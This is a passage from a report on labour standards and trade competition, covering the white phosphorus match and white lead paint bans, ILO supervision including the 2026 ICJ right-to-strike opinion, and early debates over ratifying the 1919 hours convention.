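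That estimate carries very little information, however, because its instrument barely predicted investment. The first-stage F statistic, which measures an instrument's strength, was 0.16, and researchers usually want it to be above 10. The prediction worked much better, with an F statistic of about 20, when Im and McLaren let the effect vary with the distance to a country's competitors for investment. The effect for a typical country was then slightly positive but not distinguishable from zero. Union rights tended to improve with foreign investment where competitors were nearby and to weaken where they were far away, which is the reverse of what a race between close neighbours would produce.

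### The standards of customers

In *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) studied 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002 and found that those exporting to countries with strong labour laws tended to have stronger labour laws themselves. They call this a California effect, because carmakers elsewhere adapted to California's strict limits on exhaust fumes to sell cars there.

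The mechanism is less direct for labour than for cars. A customs officer can test a car's exhaust but cannot tell from a shirt whether its maker was allowed to strike, and world trade rules generally prevent governments from turning goods away on such grounds. Greenhill and colleagues therefore emphasise the role of importing companies, which worry about campaigners, shareholders and bad publicity and put pressure on their suppliers. They also warn that the effect depends on the buyers, and that trade could lower standards if countries with poor labour rights bought most of the world's exports.

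Customers influenced law more than practice, whereas Davies and Vadlamannati found that rivals influenced practice more than law. Both results could arise if governments passed laws to reassure foreign buyers and then enforced them loosely to keep costs down, although neither study observed governments making that choice. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi looked specifically at practice and found no downward pressure from rival exporters, even in a check that accounted for the standards of export customers.

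Some evidence on working conditions themselves comes from Brazil. SciPod, a website that summarizes research for general readers, reports that Patrick Wagner and Damian Raess compared Brazilian municipalities by their companies' investments in Europe. They found that such investment led to fewer people working more than 48 hours a week, less informal work and more permanent contracts at home. One reason, according to union documents, may be that companies wanting acceptance in Europe had reputations to protect and dealt with unions that shared information across borders. In a 2024 follow-up, Wagner and Raess found that developing countries' investment in the United States did not have the same effect.

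### What a fair reader may conclude

Davies and Vadlamannati used the same data from Mosley, for the same years, as Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, so the choice of rights index does not explain their central disagreement. They differed over who counts as a rival and what countries compete for. The evidence against a race to the bottom is better for exports, where Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi measured competition much more closely than earlier researchers had. The question is more open for investment. Olney's results support a race in employment protection among rich countries, and Davies and Vadlamannati's suggest one in enforcement among countries with weak standards, but both depend heavily on whether the instruments have removed common trends. Im and McLaren's results are evidence against a general effect but do not rule one out.

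Trade competition, then, has lowered labour standards in some places but not everywhere. Most of these results concern union rights, which some economists would not expect countries to gain much by suppressing. The politicians of 1919 worried more about child labour and long hours. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi list wages, hours and safety among what remains to be tested. A finding that exporters do not compete by weakening unions is only limited evidence that they do not compete by lengthening the working day.

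A race to the bottom could start even if lower standards attracted no investment. Davies and Vadlamannati point out that politicians might cut standards in the mistaken belief that this attracts investment, and countries would then cut theirs in response to one another.

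## The bans on white phosphorus matches and white lead paint

The statistical studies leave out poisons at work, but two older cases offer some evidence on them. Most industrial countries had given up white phosphorus matches by the early 1920s. In 1921 the ILO adopted a convention against white lead, then a common pigment in house paint, yet a century later fewer than half of countries have confirmed that they have binding controls on lead paint.

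### Phossy jaw

Matches tipped with white phosphorus would strike on any surface, but the fumes destroyed the jawbones of some of the workers who made them. The disease, phosphorus necrosis, was commonly known as phossy jaw. In a medical history, Howard Fischer writes that symptoms began about five years after a worker started the job and that up to 40 per cent of patients died. Surgeons could do little except cut out the diseased bone.

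Manufacturers could avoid the poison by using red phosphorus, which makes a safety match that strikes only on a prepared surface. At the end of the nineteenth century they gained a second option, phosphorus sesquisulfide, which does not cause the disease and makes a match that strikes anywhere.

Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872, Denmark in 1874 and France in 1897. Countries that exported matches were slower. In March 1908 the British home secretary, Herbert Gladstone, confirmed that Norway and Sweden forbade the sale of these matches at home but let factories make them for export (Hansard, 1908). This protected Scandinavian households but left match workers exposed. A Norwegian factory that gave up white phosphorus risked losing its British customers to a Swedish one that kept it, which is the problem Lloyd George later described for British goods in neutral markets.

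### The Berne convention and Britain's change of mind

In September 1906 Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland signed the convention that the private association in Basel had promoted. Its first article, which the ILO's *White Phosphorus Recommendation* of 1919 reprints, commits them to prohibit the manufacture, importation and sale of white phosphorus matches. Because of the import ban, a manufacturer that stopped using white phosphorus would not lose sales at home to foreign competitors that still used it. The ban on manufacture ruled out the Scandinavian arrangement.

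Britain told its delegates not to sign. Gladstone later gave two reasons, recorded in Hansard's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Bill*. The government had hoped to control the disease through stricter factory regulations. A ban on imports would also have given the two or three firms with patents on safe matches an unfair advantage over other British manufacturers.

Both objections disappeared within two years. The new regulations proved expensive for the trade, and the patent owners agreed to license their processes to competitors at a nominal price. The manufacturers then told the Home Office that they would accept a ban if it also covered imports. Earl Beauchamp presented the bill to the House of Lords in December 1908. According to Hansard, he said that Britain had imported about 10 million gross of boxes of matches the year before, of which some 4 million gross, or 576 million boxes,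 were not safety matches. He thought most of these contained white phosphorus, and he did not expect the ban to make strike-anywhere matches more expensive to produce.

By then the disease was rare in Britain. Ten firms still used white phosphorus, and Hansard records that nine had reported no cases in five years, while the tenth had reported five cases. The Earl of Ronaldshay, a Conservative member of the Commons, argued that the disease was therefore already preventable, and that a ban would help manufacturers form a trust and raise prices. Gladstone replied that the low figures depended on constant watchfulness and costly rules. A ban would be easier to police, since an inspector would only have to look for a substance instead of checking ventilation, cleanliness and the separation of dangerous processes.

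Parliament passed the *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Act 1908* on 21 December. It banned manufacture and import from 1910 and retail sale from 1911, allowed inspectors to take samples for analysis, and let the Board of Trade force patent owners to grant licences. A week later Britain notified the Swiss government that it was joining the convention.

The exporters joined later, with Norway joining in 1914, Sweden in 1920 and Japan in 1921, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*). The ILO recommended at its first conference, in 1919, that all its members join, and the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) credited this with a great increase in the convention's membership. The timing fits this account for India and Australia, which joined within weeks of the conference. The recommendation's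 influence on the others is harder to judge, because some, such as Poland and Czechoslovakia, had not existed as states before the war.

### The American tax

American doctors believed for years that their country had no phossy jaw because its match factories were so clean. Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017) reprints a passage in which Alice Hamilton, a physician who studied industrial disease, recalled being told this. But in 1908 the investigator John Andrews showed her a report with more than 150 cases.

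The American Association for Labor Legislation, a reform group, began campaigning for a ban the next year. Moss (1994), in *Kindling a Flame under Federalism*, finds that nearly all the interested parties supported abolition, but that no state wanted to act first. The ILO's Preamble describes the same hesitation among countries. Within a single country, a state had no customs border at which to stop a neighbour's matches.

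Congress used a tax because its power to tax was much less open to challenge than its power to regulate factories inside the states. The Diamond Match Company had patented a sesquisulfide match for the American market in 1910. President William Howard Taft publicly asked the company to give up the patent, and it did on 28 January 1911. The Match Act of 1912 then taxed every box of white phosphorus matches heavily enough to make them unprofitable. Production stopped after the act passed, according to *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996). The United States never joined the Berne convention.

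These measures applied only to matches. In 1926 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published a bulletin by Emma Ward, *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks*, on the same disease in another industry.

### The white lead convention

White lead poisoned painters, partly through the dust they raised when they rubbed down or scraped old paint. The ILO's conference adopted the White Lead (Painting) Convention, its Convention No. 13, in November 1921. The text, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention concerning the use of white lead in painting* (1949), requires a state that ratifies it to prohibit white lead and lead sulphate in painting the inside of buildings. This prohibition has several exceptions:

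- railway stations and industrial premises, where the authorities consider lead necessary after consulting employers and workers
- artistic painting and fine lining
- white pigments containing no more than 2 per cent lead.

The convention also bars boys under eighteen and all women from industrial painting with lead, though the authorities may make exceptions for apprentices. These prohibitions did not apply until November 1927, six years after the conference.

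Painters could still use white lead outdoors, but they had to buy it as a paste or ready-made paint and have somewhere to wash, and doctors had to verify suspected cases of poisoning. The convention does not prohibit making, importing or selling white lead, so a country could ratify it and still export unlimited amounts of the pigment, much as Norway and Sweden had exported matches.

The convention prohibits white lead indoors but only regulates it outdoors, which looks like a compromise with lead producers, who had reason to resist a full ban. *White Lead (Painting) Convention, 1921*, a copy of a Wikipedia entry, reports that many countries with large lead industries have not ratified it, including the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, China and India. This is consistent with industry pressure but is weak evidence for it, because Spain and Mexico mined a good deal of lead and still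 ratified, and the United States ratifies few ILO conventions on any subject.

In 1928 Hungary ratified the white lead convention on condition that France, Britain and Germany did too. France already had, but Britain and Germany never did. Verdragenbank's *Convention concerning the use of white lead in painting* shows the convention taking effect for Hungary only in 1956, presumably after Hungary dropped its condition.

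The two treaties attracted similar numbers of states in their first seventeen years. The match convention, adopted at Berne in 1906, had 24 members by the end of 1923, and the white lead convention, adopted by the ILO in 1921, had been ratified without conditions by 24 states by the end of 1938. But by then the match convention's members included Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China, none of which has ratified the white lead convention. About sixty countries are now parties to the white lead convention, and more than twenty of them are former French territories that took over France's commitment at independence.

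### Lead paint today

National laws on lead paint now go well beyond the 1921 convention. India has never ratified it, but its 2016 rules ban the manufacture, sale, import and export of household paint with more than 90 parts per million (ppm) of lead, as Hindustan Times' *PPCB enforces lead limit in paint for safer homes* reports. The convention's limit for pigments is 2 per cent, or 20,000 ppm.

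Such laws are spreading slowly. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *2019 Update on the Global Status of Legal Limits on Lead* (2019) counted binding controls in 73 countries, or 38 per cent. The Lead Paint Alliance (2025), which UNEP and the World Health Organization (WHO) lead, counted 94, or 48 per cent, as of January 2024. The WHO still put the share at under half in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *WHO urges countries to step up efforts to prevent lead exposure* (2026).

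A national ban may also fail to keep lead paint out of the shops. Cameroon banned it in 2017, but a 2023 study cited in IPEN's *Lead Chromates, Pigments in Lead Paint, on the Agenda for Global Regulation* (2025) found it was still widely sold. IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against toxic chemicals, wants governments to control trade in lead chromates, the main lead pigments in paint today, under the Rotterdam Convention. That treaty requires an exporting country to notify the importing country and get its consent before shipping a listed chemical. Cameroon, Morocco, Switzerland and Australia have reported their bans under the convention, and a review committee was due to consider lead chromates in September 2026. Listing the pigments would give customs officers useful information, but a country that wanted them could still agree to buy them.

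### Why the match ban worked faster

| | White phosphorus matches | White lead paint |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Available at little or no extra cost once the patents were open | Zinc-based whites in 1921, though many painters preferred lead outdoors; lead-free pigments widely available now |
| Chemical test | Any match containing white phosphorus was illegal | A tin of lead paint was legal, and only its use indoors broke the rule |
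| Producers | Ten British firms in 1908 | A limited number of pigment makers, but a vast number of painters |
| Trade | Ban on manufacture, import and sale | No restriction in the 1921 convention |
| Harm | Disfigured jaws among match workers | Slow poisoning, often unnoticed, of painters and children |

With only two cases and five differences, we cannot measure how much each difference mattered, but Britain's change of mind offers a clue. Between 1906 and 1908, stricter regulation proved expensive, rival firms gained access to the patents, and the government offered to shut out foreign matches. The manufacturers then stopped resisting. The disease was no more visible in 1908 than in 1906, and matches were no easier to test, so the cost of switching and protection from imports seem to have been decisive, at least for the manufacturers.

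The chemical test mattered more for enforcement. An inspector could prove a breach by testing a sample from a match factory. Under the white lead convention, finding lead in a paint shop did not prove a breach, because the paint might be meant for a permitted use such as painting a fence. Inspectors would have had to visit buildings and test the walls. Modern laws that limit the lead in the paint itself remove this difficulty, and campaigners can now check a can with a handheld X-ray device.

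Enforcement is still hardest where nobody can identify the producer. SunStar's *7 paint firms certified lead-safe* reports that seven companies with 90 to 95 per cent of the Philippine market have passed independent lead tests. Yet Journal Online's *Warning Out On Fluorescent Green And Yellow Spray Paints* describes a spray paint sold online with 63,100 ppm of lead, about 700 times the legal limit, and no manufacturer's name on the can.

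Visible harm did not automatically help the match campaign, because cases could be hidden or missed. Lehmann (2017), in *Match-making in Britain from 1827 to 1910*, describes British companies covering up cases until the 1890s, and American doctors overlooked the disease until Andrews looked for it. But once an investigator had found the victims, what had happened to them was hard to deny. Lead poisoning, by contrast, may show no symptoms until the damage is done, and a child's learning difficulties can have many other causes.

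A ban on a dangerous input is therefore most likely to succeed when all producers can switch to a substitute at a similar cost, and when the law prohibits the substance itself in manufacturing, imports and sales. It also helps if there are few factories to inspect and the injury is hard to mistake for something else.

### Did the substitute do the work alone?

Judging by the dates, manufacturers would probably have kept using white phosphorus for longer if governments had not banned it, even though chemists had developed substitutes. Finland and Denmark banned it in the 1870s, when the only substitute was the less convenient safety match. In Britain, William Booth of the Salvation Army set up a factory that used red phosphorus in 1891, but ten firms were still using white phosphorus in 1908 and continued until the law stopped them.

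The American case is less clear. Congress passed the tax little more than a year after Diamond released its patent, and manufacturers might have switched without the tax. Knowledge (XXG), another copy of Wikipedia, reports that a heavy Russian tax, imposed in 1892 and doubled in 1905, had cut white phosphorus matches to one match in fifty by 1906. If that figure is right, a government could nearly eliminate these matches without a treaty by making them more expensive than the substitute.

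National laws therefore deserve more of the credit than the Berne convention. Finland, Denmark and France acted before it existed, and the United States acted outside it. The convention's clearest contribution was to combine a ban on production with a ban on imports, and Britain adopted both when it joined. Norway and Sweden, which had supplied Britain with white phosphorus matches, joined only after Britain had closed its market to them.

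## How ILO conventions are adopted, ratified and supervised

A state that ratified the white lead convention and then broke it would have had to answer questions in Geneva but would not have paid a fine. The same is true of ILO conventions today. Convention No. 87 of 1948, which protects the right to form trade unions and employers' organizations, is a useful example because it has been through almost every stage of the ILO's procedure.

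### From proposal to vote

Two union federations raised trade union rights with the UN's Economic and Social Council. In March 1947 the Council asked the ILO to put the issue on its conference's agenda, according to *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), an advisory opinion by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court.

Under Article 14 of the ILO constitution, the Governing Body decides the conference's agenda. The Governing Body is the ILO's executive and has 56 members, with 28 representing governments, 14 employers and 14 workers. Governments, employers' and workers' organizations and other international bodies can suggest subjects. If a government objects to an item, the conference can keep it by a two-thirds vote under Article 16.

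The conference normally discusses a proposed convention twice, a year apart. Its secretariat, the International Labour Office, compares national laws and asks governments what the text should contain. After the first discussion, it drafts a text and collects comments, and the next conference settles the wording. Convention No. 87 came before the conference in 1947, and delegates adopted it on 9 July 1948. Between the two sessions, the secretariat asked governments whether recognising public officials' right to form unions should leave open the question of their right to strike. Most said it should, and some added that the convention had nothing to do with strikes. The secretariat left strikes out of the draft.

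Under Article 19, a convention needs two thirds of the votes cast to be adopted. If all 187 member states sent their four delegates and everyone voted, that would be 499 of 748 votes. Governments would have 374, so they could not adopt a convention without support from employers or workers. If a text falls short, Article 21 allows the states that support it to make the agreement among themselves.

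### What a ratifying state takes on

A government has a year to bring a new convention before its parliament, or eighteen months in exceptional cases, and it does not have to recommend ratification. If it never submits the text, any other member can report it to the Governing Body under Article 30. A government that decides against ratifying must still describe its law and practice when the Governing Body asks.

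The ILO had adopted 192 conventions by May 2026 and adopted No. 193, on platform work, later that year. In *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards*, Novitz and Hendy (2026) count 158 ratifications of Convention No. 87.

A state that ratifies a convention has to accept the whole text. Many other treaties let a government exclude a clause by making a reservation. The ILO refuses reservations because employers and workers also voted on the text, and governments cannot change it among themselves. Any flexibility has to be in the convention from the start. Under Convention No. 87, for instance, national law determines how far the guarantees apply to the army and the police. Hungary's condition on the white lead convention was not a reservation, since it only delayed the commitment.

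A state can also denounce, or formally withdraw from, a convention, but only at certain times. Most conventions, including No. 87, allow this during a one-year window every ten years, counted from the date the convention first came into force. No. 87 came into force on 4 July 1950, so its next window opens in July 2030, and a state that misses it remains bound for ten more years. Under Article 1 of the ILO Constitution, a state that leaves the ILO also remains bound by the conventions it has ratified for their full period. This should reassure other governments, since a competitor cannot lawfully drop a protection as soon as its exports fall.

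### How the ILO deals with a breach

Article 22 requires governments to report every year on each convention they have ratified. In practice the ILO asks for a report every three years on the most important conventions and every six years on most others. Governments must send copies to their national employers' and workers' organizations, which can submit their own comments to the ILO. If a ministry reports that the law is working well, for example, a union can respond with a list of members who were dismissed.

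The Committee of Experts on the Application of Conventions and Recommendations, which dates from 1926, examines these documents. The Governing Body appoints its 20 members as individuals. The committee sends a government a "direct request" when it needs information or has a technical question, and publishes an "observation" when it finds a serious problem. Each year at the conference, a tripartite committee on the application of standards selects about two dozen cases from these observations and calls on the governments concerned to explain themselves in public.

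Unions, employers and other states can also start a case without waiting for the next report.

| Procedure | Who can start it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Representation (Articles 24 and 25) | An employers' or workers' organization | The Governing Body asks the government to respond and may publish the exchange |
| Complaint (Articles 26 to 29) | Another state that has ratified the convention, a conference delegate or the Governing Body | A commission of inquiry establishes the facts and recommends steps and deadlines |
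| Complaint to the Committee on Freedom of Association, a tripartite body of 18 members | Usually a workers' organization, sometimes an employers' one | Recommendations on union rights, even to a state that has not ratified the conventions |

After a commission of inquiry reports, the government has three months to say whether it accepts the recommendations or will take the case to the ICJ, whose decision is final. If the government then fails to carry them out, the Governing Body may, under Article 33, recommend to the conference any action it considers "wise and expedient". The 1919 text referred to economic measures, but the ILO removed those words in 1946.

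### Article 33 in Myanmar and Belarus

The ILO has used Article 33 only three times in more than a century, against Myanmar in 2000 and 2025 and against Belarus in 2023, according to *Belarusian trade union representatives discuss implementation of ILO Article 33 in Oslo* (Bart, 2026).

Workers' delegates complained about forced labour in Myanmar in 1996. Two years later a commission of inquiry found that the army and local officials were forcing people to carry military supplies and build roads, among other things. The government did not carry out the commission's recommendations. In June 2000 the conference asked governments, employers and workers to review their dealings with Myanmar and make sure they were not helping it continue forced labour. The resolution did not prescribe sanctions, and most members did little. The European Union had already withdrawn Myanmar's trade preferences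 over forced labour in 1997. The United States banned imports from Myanmar in 2003, for reasons that included both forced labour and the suppression of democracy.

Myanmar's rulers made some concessions. They issued an order against forced labour shortly before the resolution took effect, admitted an ILO liaison officer in 2002, and agreed in 2007 that victims could complain to the officer without being punished. But soldiers kept using forced labour. After a partly civilian government took office in 2011, parliament repealed the colonial laws that permitted it, and the ILO lifted its measures in 2012 and 2013. Nobody can say how much of this was due to Article 33, because the government also wanted relief from Western sanctions. The liaison office and its complaints procedure are easier to credit to the ILO, which had negotiated both.

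Myanmar's army seized power again in 2021. A new commission of inquiry reported in August 2023 that the country was breaking both Convention No. 87 and the forced labour convention, and in June 2025 the conference again asked members to review their relations with Myanmar. Singsit (2026) reports in *IndustriALL demands ILO cut funding to Myanmar junta over labour abuse* that a year later an international union federation was still calling for more sanctions and an end to Myanmar's trade preferences.

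In 2004, a commission of inquiry found serious state interference in Belarus's trade unions. The European Union withdrew the country's trade preferences in 2007, but the government did not carry out most of the commission's recommendations, and in 2022 it dissolved the main independent unions. The conference did not use Article 33 until June 2023, nineteen years after the inquiry. It asked members to review their relations with Belarus and not to send back trade unionists who had fled. Bart, who writes for a Belarusian union organization in exile, sees no fundamental change since then. Some activists are still in prison, and others continue their work from abroad. In October 2026, exiled unionists from both countries met with a Norwegian tripartite committee in Oslo to discuss how to put the resolutions into practice.

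Both governments saw independent unions as a threat to their hold on power. The ILO depended on other states to impose consequences for repression, and those states had their own trade and diplomatic interests to consider. Article 33 is therefore weak against a government that expects to lose power by complying. But these are extreme cases, and most breaches never reach this stage.

### Duties without ratification

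A state cannot breach a convention it has not ratified. In 1998 the conference partly filled this gap with the Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work, under which every member has to respect, promote and realize certain principles simply because it belongs to the ILO. At first these were the core rights at issue in the trade disputes of the 1990s, such as freedom of association and freedom from forced labour. In 2022 the conference added safety and health, which raised the number of conventions the ILO calls fundamental from eight to ten.

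The duty covers the principles behind these conventions but not their detailed articles. The ILO can ask a state that has not ratified them for reports and offer it help, but the declaration does not allow a complaint under Article 26 or action under Article 33. India, for example, has not ratified Convention No. 87 or its companion on collective bargaining, No. 98. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) reports that one reason is Indian law restricting strikes and other collective action by civil servants. India must still respect the principle of freedom of association, but it has kept those restrictions. The ILO declaration, like the WTO's of 1996, rules out using labour standards for protectionism, which made it easier for developing countries to accept.

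### The employers' challenge

Although Convention No. 87 does not mention strikes, the ILO's supervisory bodies gradually came to treat them as protected. In 1959 the Committee of Experts thought that a ban on strikes might breach the convention. By 1992 it was sure that Article 3, which gives unions the right to organize their activities, covered strikes. The employers had begun to object in 1989. They argued that the conference had never agreed to a right to strike, and that only the ICJ had authority to interpret a convention.

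In 2012 the employers' representatives refused to discuss any case that involved the right to strike. Employers and workers then could not agree on which governments to call before the conference committee. The committee therefore examined no cases that year, and governments accused of breaking unrelated conventions also escaped questioning. Employers have only a quarter of the conference's votes, but they could block the list of cases because the committee relied on the two groups to agree on it. The committee has avoided the right to strike in its conclusions on individual cases ever since. Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* adds that the objection weakened the rule, because the employers could now say that the ILO was divided over it.

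Talks went on for eleven years. Under Article 37 of the constitution, disputes over interpretation go to the ICJ, and in July 2023 the workers' group asked the Governing Body to refer this one. If all 56 members vote, the 14 workers' representatives need the support of 15 of the 28 governments for a majority. They won the vote on 10 November 2023, over the employers' objections. The workers had also wanted the court to decide whether the Committee of Experts could find a right to strike in the convention and define the limits of that right, but the final resolution left that question out.

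The Standard's *Top UN court to rule on right to strike* describes the October 2025 hearings. Harold Koh, speaking for the unions, warned that if the court ruled against the right to strike, employers would contest it country by country, starting in those with compliant courts. Rita Yip, speaking for the employers, called this alarmist, saying that national laws already protected strikes.

### The court's opinion

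On 21 May 2026 the International Court of Justice advised, by ten votes to four, that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. The Court began with the convention's text. Article 3 gives unions the right to organize their activities, and Article 10 describes them as organizations that further and defend their members' interests. Striking is an activity that serves this purpose, and the convention does not exclude it.

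The court then looked at two UN human rights treaties of 1966. One expressly protects the right to strike, and both refer to Convention No. 87. Nearly every state that has ratified the convention has also joined these treaties, which the court took as a sign that the states share an understanding of what freedom of association includes. It found confirmation in regional human rights law, in the fact that most ratifying states accept the right to strike, and in the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, to which it gave "great weight".

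The drafting record was the hardest evidence for the majority to reconcile with its conclusion. In 1948 the secretariat wrote that governments were apparently justified in saying that the convention concerned freedom of association and not strikes. The court called the record inconclusive because the questionnaire had asked only about public officials and most governments had limited their answers to that group.

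UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* quotes two of the dissenting judges. Peter Tomka thought the convention protects the formation, autonomy and internal administration of organizations, but not particular forms of economic action. Xue Hanqin described the opinion as "human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation". In *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, Pradhan (2026) agrees with the result but questions how the court dealt with state consent.

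The court accepted that the ratifying states' practice did not establish an agreement among them, because several had objected. It then inferred a common understanding from the human rights treaties, which some of the objecting states had also joined. Costa Rica and Switzerland, for instance, had accepted the treaty clause on strikes without reservation. This inference is open to criticism, because a state can promise a right in one treaty without believing that an older one already contains it. The argument from the text of Convention No. 87 does not have this weakness and seems the stronger ground for the opinion.

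The opinion is not binding, and the court expressly declined to determine the content, scope or conditions of the right to strike. Governments can still argue about whether civil servants may strike, and whether workers may strike in support of a strike elsewhere. Leiden Law Blog expects the existing decisions of the Committee on Freedom of Association to settle such questions, since employers, workers and governments agreed on them before 2012. The powers of the Committee of Experts also remain in dispute. The Governing Body was due to take up the opinion in November 2026.

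Employers had some reason to complain. They had voted on a text in 1948, and a committee on which they did not sit later found in it something they did not think they had accepted. If experts can extend a convention in this way, employers may become less willing to vote for new ones. But the employers' group also used its place in the supervisory system to stop work on conventions that nobody disputed. Employers' participation in a tripartite body makes its rules more acceptable to business, but it also lets employers disrupt the body's work by withholding their cooperation.

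An outside court can end such a deadlock over what a rule means, but it cannot make the losing side cooperate afterwards. Article 37 would have allowed the ILO to go to the ICJ much earlier. It also allows the ILO to set up its own tribunal for quick decisions, but the ILO has never done so. Bogg (2026), in *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice*, finds it ironic that the employers' own "strike" in 2012 led to the recognition of the right to strike.

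### Does the ILO have teeth?

Critics who say that the ILO cannot enforce its standards can point out that a government faces no financial penalty for ignoring all of its committees. Wolters Kluwer cites an index by the International Trade Union Confederation in which 131 countries, or 87 per cent of those surveyed, restricted or prohibited strikes in 2025, the highest number since the survey began. The confederation was a party to the dispute, and some restrictions, such as those on the police, are compatible with Convention No. 87. Even so, the convention has 158 ratifications, so many of these countries must have ratified it.

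Publicity works better when people inside a country can use it. The day after the court's opinion, the Canadian Labour Congress' *Canada’s unions helped secure a historic ICJ ruling* (2026) cited it to argue against weakening the national labour code. Daily Tribune's *Labor group seeks stronger protection for striking workers* (2026) describes a similar effort in the Philippines. A company had sued a union for 64.76 million pesos over a 14-day strike and lost, but a coalition of unions feared that the cost of defending such a case would deter other workers from striking. The coalition cited the opinion when it asked the Philippine Congress to ban retaliatory claims for damages. Neither campaign had changed the law when these reports were published. In Belarus, where the state has dissolved the independent unions, nobody could openly run such a campaign.

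Some governments break a convention because their laws are out of date or they have too few trained inspectors. A fine would not help them much, but advice on drafting laws or training inspectors might. In 2022 the Committee of Experts asked Kiribati to change its law on strikes, and Kiribati later reported that it had done so. Such cases suggest that supervision can correct a law when the government has no strong reason to resist. Whether ratification improves working conditions is a separate question, which researchers have studied for child labour.

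The case for publicity and technical help is therefore fairly good for governments willing to comply, and poor for those determined not to. Technical help also depends on the ILO's budget. The Straits Times' *UN labour agency chief Houngbo wins second term, AI and funding in focus* reported in November 2026 that the United States, traditionally the largest contributor, had withheld its payments, and that the ILO might have to cut staff.

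## The 1919 Hours of Work Convention and the eight-hour day

Shorter hours are a better test of the founders' argument about competition than trade union rights, because they affect costs directly. For example, unions in the textile mills of Yorkshire's West Riding negotiated a cut in the working week from 55½ hours to 48. If a mill kept weekly wages the same and its workers produced no more per hour, the labour cost of its cloth would have risen by nearly 16 per cent.

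Working hours were the first item on the agenda of the ILO's first conference, which opened in Washington in October 1919. According to *The First International Labour Conference, 1919*, by the conference's secretary-general, Harold Butler, employers and workers each formed a group and proposed amendments to the draft on hours. Tom Shaw, a British trade unionist who chaired the committee on the convention, later said that the workers had given up stronger terms because the British delegates warned that their government might not support those terms. The conference adopted the convention by 82 votes to 2.

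### What the convention requires

The International Labour Organisation's *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, 1919* (1919), known as Convention No. 1, limits work in mines, factories, construction and transport to eight hours a day and 48 a week. It does not apply to managers or to firms that employ only members of one family. It also allows longer hours in several situations:

- Workers may do up to nine hours on some days if they work fewer than eight on others.
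- Shift workers may exceed the limits if their hours average eight a day and 48 a week over three weeks.
- In processes that must run day and night, the week may average 56 hours.
- Employers may exceed the limits after an accident or for urgent repairs.
- Governments may permit overtime under exceptional pressure of work, but must cap it and require at least one and a quarter times normal pay.

Employers must post their working hours where workers can see them and keep a record of overtime.

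The convention gives Japan a limit of 57 hours a week, or 60 in raw silk, and India a limit of 60. It leaves out China, Persia and Siam. An Indian mill could therefore comply and still have each employee work a quarter longer than a British mill could.

The convention needed only two ratifications to take effect, which it did in June 1921. A state that ratified early was therefore bound even if its main competitors were not, and it could not withdraw until the convention had been in force for ten years.

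### Britain's railways and overtime

In July 1921 the Minister of Labour told the House of Commons that Britain would not ratify the convention, though ratification should have been fairly easy. A joint conference of British employers and unions had recommended a 48-hour law in 1919, and the government had instructed its delegates in Washington to support a 48-hour week.

Hansard (1921) records two main objections. The railway agreement guaranteed 48 hours of work a week, excluding Sundays, and some railwaymen also worked every second or third Sunday at a higher rate, so their regular week was longer than the convention allowed. Agreements in many other industries also provided for overtime, which the convention treated as exceptional, and the minister did not want officials to override those agreements.

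George Barnes, who had voted for the convention as a government delegate, replied that he had secured its overtime clauses on the government's own instructions. He proposed renegotiating the railway agreement or, if that failed, excluding the railways from the convention. He also pointed out that India, whose jute mills competed with Dundee's, had accepted a 60-hour week. Britain could hardly ask India to shorten its hours while refusing to bind itself.

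The minister had considered ratifying with reservations but feared that the convention would lose much of its value if every country added its own exceptions. He preferred to negotiate a more flexible text, but the ILO's Governing Body rejected that idea in 1923. The following year a Labour government introduced a bill to apply the convention. Hansard's *Washington Hours Convention* records the government's promise to go ahead whatever other European governments did, but Labour lost office before the bill could pass.

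### The London agreement of 1926

Meanwhile, competition was putting pressure on the shorter week. In 1925 British engineering employers responded to a wage claim by asking for longer hours, arguing that workers elsewhere in Europe worked longer and earned less. Employers and unions then jointly asked the Minister of Labour for an international agreement on hours. A Dutch labour official defended longer hours in his country by arguing that other countries' actions would otherwise cause unemployment there. Margaret Bondfield, a Labour MP who read his letter to the Commons, was certain that he meant Britain. Both cases, recorded in Hansard, are clear examples of the reasoning in the ILO's Preamble, though employers resisting a wage claim and an official defending longer hours both had a motive to exaggerate the foreign threat.

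In March 1926 the new Conservative Minister of Labour, Arthur Steel-Maitland, invited his counterparts from Belgium, France, Germany and Italy to London. Their governments had been interpreting the convention differently. One might count only the time a worker was actively working, while another also counted time spent waiting. The ministers agreed on a common approach to this question, to overtime, to making up lost time and to the railways. The Spectator (1926) now hoped for ratification, since without a common interpretation countries could have used overtime to evade the convention. The prime minister had already told Parliament that Britain would ratify if the London meeting reached agreement.

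The ministers also arranged to exchange lists of the continuous processes in which they would allow a 56-hour week, eight hours above the normal limit. Germany asked the others to keep this arrangement out of the published text, fearing that it would make a bill harder to get through the German parliament. A Belgian delegate later blamed a "secret clause" for the delay in ratification. The British government replied that there was only a verbal understanding and that it had delayed nothing (Hansard, 1927).

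### Waiting for one another

Belgium ratified without conditions later in 1926. The ratification bill repeated one from 1921, as Soudan (1926) notes in *Projet de loi portant approbation de la Convention de Washington*. The lower house passed it by 111 votes to 3, according to the Auckland Star's *Labour Conference* (1926). Several other governments preferred conditional ratification. The main positions in February 1927, as ministers and MPs described them to the Commons, were as follows.

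| State | Progress | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Ratified | None |
| France | Senate had approved a bill | Germany and Britain also ratify |
| Germany | Bill under discussion | The chief industrial states of western Europe also ratify |
| Austria | Ratified conditionally | Belgium, Britain, France, Germany and Italy also ratify |
| Britain | No decision | No formal condition, but wanted the same interpretation and adequate enforcement everywhere |

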